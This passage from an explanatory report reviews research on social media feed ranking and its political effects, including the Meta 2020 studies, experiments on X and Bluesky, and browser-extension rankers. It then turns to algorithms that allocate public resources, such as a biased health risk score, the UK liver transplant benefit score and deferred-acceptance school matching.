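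Other research has found a gap between the two kinds of preference. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers let people choose the values they wanted in their feed, then reordered the posts using labels from a language model. The new order did not correlate with the engagement-based one. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between news that draws engagement and news that a good feed should put first. They also judged the feed as a whole, for example by whether it balanced different perspectives. X's transformer scores each post separately, so it cannot aim for that balance. The later adjustments for variety only make neighbouring posts less alike.

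A poll suggests that many Americans would prefer a feed without algorithmic ranking. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users of social media, 44% preferred the algorithmic feed and 38% the chronological one. They may use social media so much because the algorithm suits them, or they may have grown used to it. Either way, an operator that judges its feed by total time spent will mostly measure the habits of these heavy users, who are more likely to prefer the algorithm.

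### Teaching people what to post

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking does more than choose among existing posts; it also has an important effect on what people post next. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, and people who post notice which messages spread and gradually produce more like them. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with natural selection.

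In the example, the author of Q gets more readers than the author of P. If both want an audience, Q's author will write more provocative posts, and P's author may start to. Eventually the pool of candidates contains more posts like Q. A user who switches to a chronological feed will still see some of them, because the authors they follow write for other users' algorithmic feeds.

This makes the effect hard to detect. A typical experiment gives some users a different feed and compares them with the rest, but both groups read posts from the same authors. If ranking has made all those authors angrier, the comparison won't show it. Experiments on whether feeds change people's political beliefs have had mixed results, and Clementson therefore thinks feeds could still be seriously harming the supply of information.

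His commentary does not measure how much the supply has changed. Authors, including newspaper headline writers, adapted to their audiences long before feeds existed. But people clearly do study the ranking. Within days of X's August release, Hutchinson (2026) relayed advice on working within the system in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick goes through each new version of the code with an AI model's help and publishes lists of what "the algorithm likes".

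X has begun to respond to posts that exploit its weights. According to Mick, it added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. If a post gets the label for replies, the ranking is supposed to ignore its predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that X had turned this on, because the final switch is missing from the public code. If the labels work, they will discourage the crudest bait, such as asking people to comment "yes". It is harder to see how they would catch posts that are just infuriating, which is the kind the 2026 study was about.

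This is the same feedback that Perdomo and colleagues described for loans, but here it works through authors who know they are being ranked. It also creates an externality. When two users enjoy arguing with each other, they make such arguments more rewarding to start, and other people have to scroll past them.

### Who sets the weights?

X sets the weights in its feed algorithm and changes them often. Mick records that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, in four steps. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty for "not interested" fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Most users will not know that anything has changed, and even people who follow every change can easily misjudge its direction.

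Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said engineers would consider code submitted by outsiders, and that he imagined an algorithm made "by the public". But X decides which suggestions to accept, and Musk can order changes himself. In October he announced two changes to the recommendations, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Users can leave, but most of the people they want to reach will still be on X.

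TikTok shows that a government may pay far more attention to who controls a feed than to how it ranks posts. American politicians feared that China could use the app to collect data on its users or to influence what they saw. A 2024 law therefore required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American app or have it banned. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of it, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture became responsible for retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data.

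Retraining alone could change what Americans see, even if the new owners never adjust the ranking weights by hand. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. Outsiders are therefore also limited in what they can learn from X's code, because X has released synthetic data for experiments but not the records of real behaviour it used to train its model.

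The TikTok law reduced one foreign government's potential influence over the feed, which may have been a good reason to pass it. But it gave users no say in whether the app should favour, for example, videos they finish or videos they would recommend to a friend. The new owners have the same commercial reason as the old ones to keep people watching.

Some platforms let individuals choose their feed instead. Bluesky, a competitor of X, lets people pick a feed that someone else designed or build their own. This would satisfy many of the people who told YouGov they wanted a chronological feed. It has less effect on what people post, because they will write for whichever feed is most widely used. Someone who opts out of that feed also still lives among voters who use it, so individual choice cannot replace a collective decision about the feeds that reach most of the public.

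## Do feed algorithms change political beliefs?

Changing a feed can shift some people's political opinions, but researchers have measured only small shifts, and several large experiments found none. The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign some people a different feed for days or months, then ask everyone the same questions.

Some of the questions ask for opinions, such as how urgent a problem immigration is. Others measure *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. People usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. To compare answers to different questions, researchers convert them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to ahead of about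 54% of people.

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest series of experiments on the two platforms during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a trial that showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, removed sources that had repeatedly published misinformation.

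Later teams worked without the platforms' cooperation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use one of X's two feeds (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024) and Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) used browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds. William Brady led an experiment on Bluesky (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts, but were more interested in users' health than their politics (*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, 2026).

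| Experiment | Platform | People | Length | Change | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Over 40,000 | 3 months | Algorithm off | None on attitudes |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | None on attitudes |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Nearly 16,000 | 3 months | Untrustworthy sources removed | None on attitudes |
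| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Algorithm on or off | On: opinions 0.12 SD more conservative. Off: none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1,256 | 10 days | Hostile political posts moved down or up | About 2 degrees warmer or colder toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | 9,386 | 6 months | Five new ranking algorithms | 0.03 SD less affective polarization |
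| Northwestern University | Bluesky | 2,000 | 8 weeks | Engagement-based, chronological or "diversified" feed | Engagement-based feed made others seem more hostile |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | 664 | 6 weeks | Toxic posts hidden | Anxiety and depression symptoms up 0.15 SD |

### Meta's experiments in 2020

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of volunteers a chronological feed. These people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. They were about as polarized, and knew about as much about politics, as people who kept the algorithmic feed. Iyer (2023) adds in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they were no more or less likely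 to vote.

Other changes to the feed had no greater effect. The trial with like-minded sources tested the theory that social media polarizes people by enclosing them in "echo chambers". Participants saw about a third fewer posts from friends, groups and pages on their own side, but none of the eight measures changed, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Removing reshared posts did not reduce polarization either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which covered almost 63,000 users, found that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization or turnout.

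In the most recent result, published in July 2026, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that most people saw few posts from untrustworthy sources, but a minority saw a lot of them. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, and that 23% of users received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. The researchers removed these sources for half of the volunteers for three months, which cut exposure by about 70%. Ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, did not change.

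Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, the researcher who wrote the UTS article, called the study good science but warned against reading too much into it. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. It also counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers caught it twice, so misleading posts from other sources stayed in the feed. The estimate for the heaviest consumers, whose beliefs had the most room to change, was less precise than the overall estimate. The study is therefore good evidence that removing known untrustworthy sources does little to change a typical user's beliefs, but weaker evidence about misinformation in general.

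### The emergency measures

The academics had negotiated terms under which Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). But Meta still ran the feed that the researchers used as their baseline, and it changed that feed during the experiment.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to 63 emergency changes, which Meta called "break glass" measures, meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, taken from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One measure demoted a post by a percentage equal to the software's confidence that the post contained hate speech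 or incitement. Another demoted news publishers with low quality ratings. Meta withdrew several of the measures around the start of December 2020 and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Using another set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the emergency measures had cut the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets by about 24%, so the 40.9% figure may overstate how much Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. If a cut of that size had applied throughout the experiment, the untrustworthy share under the ordinary algorithm would still have been about 22% smaller than in the chronological feed (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This correction is rough, because the measures covered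 only part of the period and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

The original team stood by its results. Its paper had cautioned that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but this warning did not mention that the system had changed. According to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, none of the partnership's original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

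Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the chronological feed changed anyone's attitudes. But for part of the experiment, the comparison was with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm. If the usual version is more polarizing, the experiment could have missed that effect. Cunningham (2023) also points out that participants answered the questions about the two parties roughly halfway through, so the results on affective polarization do not reflect a full three months on the chronological feed.

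### Switching X's algorithm on

Meta's researchers took people off an algorithmic feed, while Gauthier and colleagues also put people on one. In July 2023 they recruited active American users of X, 76% of whom were on the algorithmic "For You" feed and the rest on the chronological "Following" feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Comparing the two assigned groups among people who started on the chronological feed shows the effect of switching the algorithm on, and the same comparison among those who started on the algorithmic feed shows the effect of switching it off.

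Switching on the algorithmic feed made people's opinions more conservative. Among those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and were less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would make someone in the middle of the population more conservative than about 55% of it.

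Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Neither change affected which party people supported or how polarized their feelings were.

To explain the asymmetry, the researchers compared the content of the two feeds. Several hundred participants installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal ones 3% more common. People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds afterwards had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

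Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching the algorithm off has so little effect. Suppose the algorithm shows someone a conservative activist's post, and the person follows the activist. The activist's posts will still appear in that person's chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. Meta's volunteers had used algorithmic feeds for years before the experiment, and may have kept following the accounts they found there and kept the opinions they formed.

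This is a plausible mechanism, but the experiment did not test it directly. A direct test would have required turning the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, or getting some of them to unfollow the accounts they had found. The data on followed accounts also cover fewer than half of the participants.

The asymmetry could have another cause. Participants were randomly assigned a feed for the study, but they had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also differ in less visible ways, such as how much they want to control what they see. They may also react more strongly to a feed they have been avoiding. Only about 1,200 participants were in this group, so the estimate for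 switching the algorithm on is much less precise than the one for switching it off.

The effect appeared to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. An algorithm that promoted liberal activists might have the opposite effect. X has replaced much of its ranking system since 2023, so the current "For You" feed may not shift opinions by the same amount or in the same direction.

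### Moving hostile posts up or down

Gauthier and colleagues could only compare the feeds that X offered. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues built their own version of the "For You" feed and changed one kind of content in it. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their feed to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and gave the post one point for each attitude it expressed. Posts with at least four points counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

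The extension changed nothing for three days, then for a week it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, cutting their exposure to such posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. People who saw fewer of them felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. Most participants did not notice that the extension had affected their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

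The two experiments are more convincing together than either would be alone because they moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the first experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show how long the change lasted. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

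Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last on more than one platform. Their extension changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, or "rankers", and chose three of the entries, to which they added two of their own:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if a classifier found qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning in them.
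- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, but also moved insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that contradicted clichés about the parties, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
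- **Add News** inserted stories on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible news outlets with varied politics, until they made up as much as 15% of the feed.

The five rankers reduced affective polarization by an average of 0.027 SD. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer toward the other side and partly because they felt cooler toward their own. The second ranker and Add News had the largest effects, at just over 0.04 SD each, and were the only ones whose individual effects were statistically significant. Moving constructive posts up without moving toxic ones down had no clear effect, although the difference between that ranker and the one that did both could be due to chance.

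All five estimates pointed in the same direction, but the researchers compared every ranker with the same control group, so an unusual control group could have produced this pattern. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence or on news knowledge, which Add News was designed to improve.

People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.2 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X, so a platform could adopt some of these rankers at little commercial cost. Users reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which filled the feed with posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow.

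### What people think of everyone else

A feed can also change what people believe about other people's politics without changing their own opinions. Bluesky let Brady's team build its own feeds and control the ranking completely. In late 2024 the team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed like those on X and Facebook, or a "diversified" feed that reduced the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts.

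The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological one before the election and almost 80% more after it. Its users came to think that people in their network disliked the other party more, but they did not start posting or sharing more hostile content. According to a summary of the team's paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the feeds did not detectably make users' views on issues more extreme.

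Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) explains that users of the engagement-based feed also thought their network was less accepting of toxic posts than it really was. Brady had expected a different distortion, and suggests that these users saw people arguing with the offenders and concluded that most of the network disapproved.

The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, as expected from its design. A more informative result is that its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement-based feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so this result might not hold on a platform where supporters of the two parties interact more often.

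### Hiding toxic posts

Hiding hostile posts might make people dislike each other less, but it may also worsen their mental health. In a working paper from the University of Warwick, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested an extension that hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier gave them a toxicity score above 0.33. After six weeks, participants had 0.15 SD more symptoms of anxiety and depression, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been.

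The researchers hid a similar number of random posts from another group to check whether any gap in the feed would have this effect, but that group's symptoms did not change. People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds also became lonelier. The harm was greater for those who saw many posts from ordinary people rather than celebrities and organisations, and almost absent among those who mainly used Reddit, where conversations are more about topics than friendships. The researchers conclude that people learn even from rude posts what their friends care about and are arguing over.

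The experiment measured mental health, so it does not show whether hiding toxic posts changes political beliefs. It had only 664 participants. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger sample, but only one of their five rankers moved toxic posts down. Users who scroll far enough can also still see a post that was moved down, unlike one that was hidden. The finding needs repeating before a platform relies on it, but a public that asked for less hostility in its feeds should know that some users might feel worse.

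### Why the results differ

One reason is that "the algorithm" meant something different in each study. Meta's chronological feed had fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, so some of the changes might have reduced polarization while others increased it. If those effects cancelled out, the study would find no overall change even though each kind of post had an effect. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by moving only the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party.

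The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Iyer reports that links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the 2020 study. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, about half of the posts on X were political. The definitions differ, since the Facebook figure includes only posts with links to news, but there was clearly more political content on X for a change in ranking to reorder.

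Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Many Americans have supported the same party for decades, and a few weeks of different posts are unlikely to change that. People are easier to persuade about a recent event, such as a criminal investigation, because they have had less time to make up their minds. This would explain why X's algorithm changed opinions on current events but not party loyalty. It does not explain how Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about the other party within a week, but their much more targeted intervention probably does.

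Longer exposure did not produce larger effects in these studies. Piccardi and colleagues measured an effect of about 2 degrees within a week, while three months on Meta's platforms produced none. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 1.5 degrees after several months. The studies used different rankers, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that small changes add up over time.

Some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because small studies can detect only large effects. Without adjustments for people's earlier answers, an effect has to exceed roughly this size before researchers can distinguish it from chance:

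margin of error = 1.96 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) SD

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 10,000 in each, the margin is 0.028 SD, about the size of the effect that Stray and colleagues found, so a Meta experiment could have missed such an effect. With 600 in each, roughly as among the participants who started on X's chronological feed, the margin is 0.11 SD. Gauthier and colleagues reduced this margin by adjusting for participants' characteristics, but effects found in a study of that size still tend to be ones that chance has exaggerated, so the true effect of switching on X's algorithm may well be below 0.12 SD.

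The experiments are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Turning off an algorithm that people have used for years seems to have little effect on their politics. Turning one on can change opinions about current events, at least on a very political platform. Deliberately changing how much hostility people see can slightly change how they feel about the other party. The first finding is based on the most participants. The second needs to be replicated on another platform, and with users who did not choose the chronological feed themselves.

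### When everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. A law or a company decision would change everyone's feed at once, and the result could be quite different.

Suppose *B*(own, others) is the average affective polarization of people with one feed while everyone else has another. If the platform replaces its old feed with a new one, the total effect has two parts:

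total effect = [*B*(new, old) − *B*(old, old)] + [*B*(new, new) − *B*(new, old)]

An experiment on individuals measures only the effect of giving a few people the new feed while everyone else keeps the old one. It does not measure the additional effect on those same people when everyone else gets the new feed too.

Suppose a ranker that moves insults down narrows the gap on the thermometer from 50 degrees to 48.5 in a trial. If everyone had it, politicians might stop insulting each other because insults no longer won them an audience, and the gap might fall to 45. Or they might learn to phrase their insults so that the classifier missed them, and the gap might return to 50. The trial would show the same 1.5-degree reduction in both cases.

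The Meta studies have this limitation too, because people with a chronological feed still had friends with algorithmic ones and saw the posts those friends found and passed on. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, points out that a new feed also changes how people interact with each other. The Twitter study *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that such trials also miss any effect of the ranking on what people post.

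Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to work better if a whole platform adopts them, because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts and creators would have a reason to be more constructive. Their extension also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These are good reasons to expect a larger effect, but nobody has tested the prediction, and it assumes creators would not find ways around the new ranking.

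Researchers could better test whether feed algorithms change political beliefs by changing the feed for whole communities, such as all the users in some cities but not in others. Something similar happened when Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a study that compared campuses as Facebook arrived and found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations. Because whole campuses joined together, that figure includes some of the effects students had on each other. No one has run a comparable test of ranking and political beliefs. Such a test would need the platform's cooperation, and even then people in different cities would read many of the same national politicians and newspapers.

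### Small effects on large populations

An effect of 0.12 SD would be hard to notice in any one person. But switching on X's algorithm raised the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. The same increase among ten million people would mean 550,000 more of them held that view. This is only an illustration, because the figure comes from active users who had previously avoided the algorithm. We also can't convert it into votes, since the experiment did not change which party people supported.

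Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree reduction as reversing about two and a half years of growth. The comparison is correct, but it makes the effect look larger than it is, because the annual growth is itself small and whatever causes it would continue. Other methods of reducing polarization, such as showing people corrections or arranging conversations, reduced it by an average of 5.4 degrees in a review the same team cites. Most of those are brief encounters, however, and their effects may wear off, whereas a platform can keep a ranker running for all its users indefinitely.

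A platform can push all its users' opinions in the same direction at once. If thousands of newspapers each persuaded their readers slightly, much of that influence would cancel out because the newspapers disagree with each other. The X experiment gives a rough minimum for what Hardt and colleagues call the company's performative power, in this case over the opinions of people new to its algorithm. Nothing in the study shows that X intended the shift, and a company that did intend one could search for a ranking with a larger effect.

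An average effect can also hide large changes in a few people. A change of 0.03 SD could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that 3% of people moved by a full standard deviation and the rest did not move. The first would hardly matter, but the second could matter a great deal if those 3% were already close to supporting political violence. Most of these experiments had too few participants to distinguish the two cases.

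## How do algorithms allocate public resources?

Public agencies and hospitals use algorithms to allocate scarce resources, such as school places, among people who may all have a good claim. Some algorithms predict who needs help most and select everyone above a cut-off. Others rank the candidates again each time a resource becomes available, and others match people with places according to their stated preferences. Agencies also use algorithms to allocate burdens, as when they use risk scores to decide whom to investigate for benefit fraud.

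### A risk score with a cut-off

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. They choose these patients using a commercial algorithm that gives each person a *risk score*, a number used to rank people by a predicted outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a hospital where patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically and doctors could consider others with lower scores.

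Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. If the hospital had selected equally sick patients at equal rates, Black patients' share of the places would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a proxy for need. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one struggles to get time off work to see a doctor. If that patient's care costs $6,000 a year and the other's costs $10,000, a cut-off of $8,000 selects only the patient who already gets more care. Comparing the predictions with the hospital's accounts would not reveal the problem, because both predictions are accurate. The algorithm did not use race, but that did not prevent the problem.

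The bias fell by 84% when the researchers changed the algorithm's target so that it no longer predicted cost alone, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. In 2024 the US health department told hospitals and insurers that take federal money to look for decision tools that use traits such as race, age or sex, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Meeting that duty will not by itself reveal a bad proxy, because someone still has to compare the scores with how ill the patients are, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

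### A formula for donated livers

Until 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient mainly by need. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, then introduced a national ranking of patients for most livers from donors who had died of brain injury. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the ranking's aims as more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

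When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both terms cover only the next five years. Ranking by need alone would favour patients close to death, including some who would soon die even with a new liver, while ranking by survival after surgery would favour robust patients who could have waited. The scheme subtracts one from the other to find the patient who would benefit most from the transplant. The patients' charity PSC Support explained when the scheme began that the inputs include the patient's age, time on the list and blood tests, as well as features of the donor.

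The five-year limit matters most to the young. The table gives invented figures for two patients.

| Patient | Years alive out of the next five, with the liver | Without it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Aged 62 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The liver goes to the 62-year-old because the score counts only the first five years. Over a whole lifetime, the younger patient might gain 25 years and the older one ten. Counting all those years would reverse the order, but it would rely on much less certain forecasts and push many older patients far down the list.

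The complaint reached the press in 2023, when agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. NHSBT replied that it had to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. About 700 people were waiting at any time, and 69 had died the year before.

Some patients can wait more safely than others, so a longer wait does not prove unfairness. The scheme moved livers from younger patients to older ones, but death rates also became more equal across ages. That result is defensible if fairness means an equal risk of dying, but people who think a 30-year-old has more to lose than an older patient will not accept it.

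*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, with no harm to survival after surgery. The later record is more mixed. The *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) in October 2025, reports that 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Some of those years included the pandemic, when NHSBT suspended the ranking for a few months. Survival a year after transplant did not change significantly.

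The ranking also determines fewer transplants than its prominence suggests. Regional centres allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which made up about a quarter of transplants over the ninety months. A random draw reserves about a tenth of the livers covered by the ranking for patients with unusual conditions, for whom a forecast of death is a poor measure of need. Doctors can also decline an offer, and one patient received 34 offers.

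NHSBT has adjusted the formula several times. It updated the statistics behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023, after discussion by its monitoring committee, it set the term for being a hospital inpatient to zero. In September 2019, when NHSBT updated its kidney and pancreas schemes, it accidentally made an untested change to the liver scheme that affected which patients appeared in the ranking. It removed the change eight days later.

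NHSBT then began a formal review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form, and the British Liver Trust helped collect the views of patients and families. NHSBT statisticians have since been examining the likely effect of the review's recommendations. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 kept the national scheme.

Outside pressure can change a ranking, as it did for heart transplants. Children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Doctors and families campaigned against the rule because children were waiting five times longer, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). On 2 December 2026, NHSBT announced that children would get much higher priority for these hearts, starting the following week.

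### Matching pupils with schools

The allocation of school places, unlike that of livers, depends on what the recipients prefer. Many cities assign places with *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Boston adopted it in 2005, twelve years before the dispute over its school start times.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are applying to three schools with one place each. The schools rank them by published rules. North gives priority to Cal, who has a sister there, then to Ben, who lives nearby. South gives priority to Ana, whose brother goes there. East will take anyone.

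| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | East |
| Ben | North | East | South |
| Cal | South | North | East |

| School | Order of priority |
|---|---|
| North | Cal, Ben, Ana |
| South | Ana, Cal, Ben |
| East | Ana, Ben, Cal |

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Ana and Ben apply to North, and Cal applies to South. North provisionally keeps Ben and rejects Ana. South provisionally keeps Cal.
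2. Ana applies to South, which prefers her to Cal and releases him.
3. Cal applies to North, which prefers him to Ben and releases Ben.
4. Ben applies to East, which has room. Nobody is left without a place, so all the offers become final.

Because every acceptance is provisional until the end, Ana loses nothing by trying North first. Under Boston's old method, schools gave out places permanently in each round. Cal would have taken South in the first round, and Ana would have ended up at East. She could have secured South only by pretending it was her first choice. Parents who understood this had an advantage over those who answered honestly, and deferred acceptance removes that advantage.

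The procedure has a drawback, as all three children end up with their second choice. If Ana and Cal swapped places, both would have their first choice and Ben would be no worse off. But Ben also wanted North and has priority over Ana there, so he could fairly object. Deferred acceptance follows priorities even when ignoring one would please more families.

A city builds its values into the algorithm through those priorities. Ranking siblings first makes life easier for families with several children, while ranking neighbours first supports local schools but can reproduce housing segregation. Ranking by test scores rewards past achievement, and a lottery gives everyone an equal chance. If North put neighbours ahead of siblings, Ben would get North and Cal would drop to East.

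Small details of the software can defeat a value that a city has chosen. Boston gave children within walking distance priority for half the places at each school. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers, Pathak and Sönmez, 2018) showed that this priority had almost no effect. The software filled the neighbourhood half first, and local children with the best lottery numbers took those places. The remaining local children had poor numbers and seldom won places in the open half. Families had argued over the priority for years before Boston dropped it in 2013.

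### Better prediction or more capacity?

School matching needs no forecasts, but agencies that help jobseekers or poor households often invest in improving their forecasts. They could instead spend the money on reaching more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, worked out when each is the better choice.

In their model, an agency wants to find the worst-off people in a population but can screen only part of it. Success is the share of the worst-off whom the agency screens. The measure of forecast quality is *R*², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the forecasts explain. An *R*² of 0 means the forecasts are useless, and 1 means they are perfect.

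Suppose an agency has 1,000 jobseekers, wants to find the 200 who are worst off, and can screen 200 people. Its forecasts have an *R*² of 0.25. The model gives these results:

| Choice | People screened | *R*² | Worst-off people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 0.25 | 87 |
| Better forecasts | 200 | 0.45 | 109 |
| More capacity | 400 | 0.25 | 138 |

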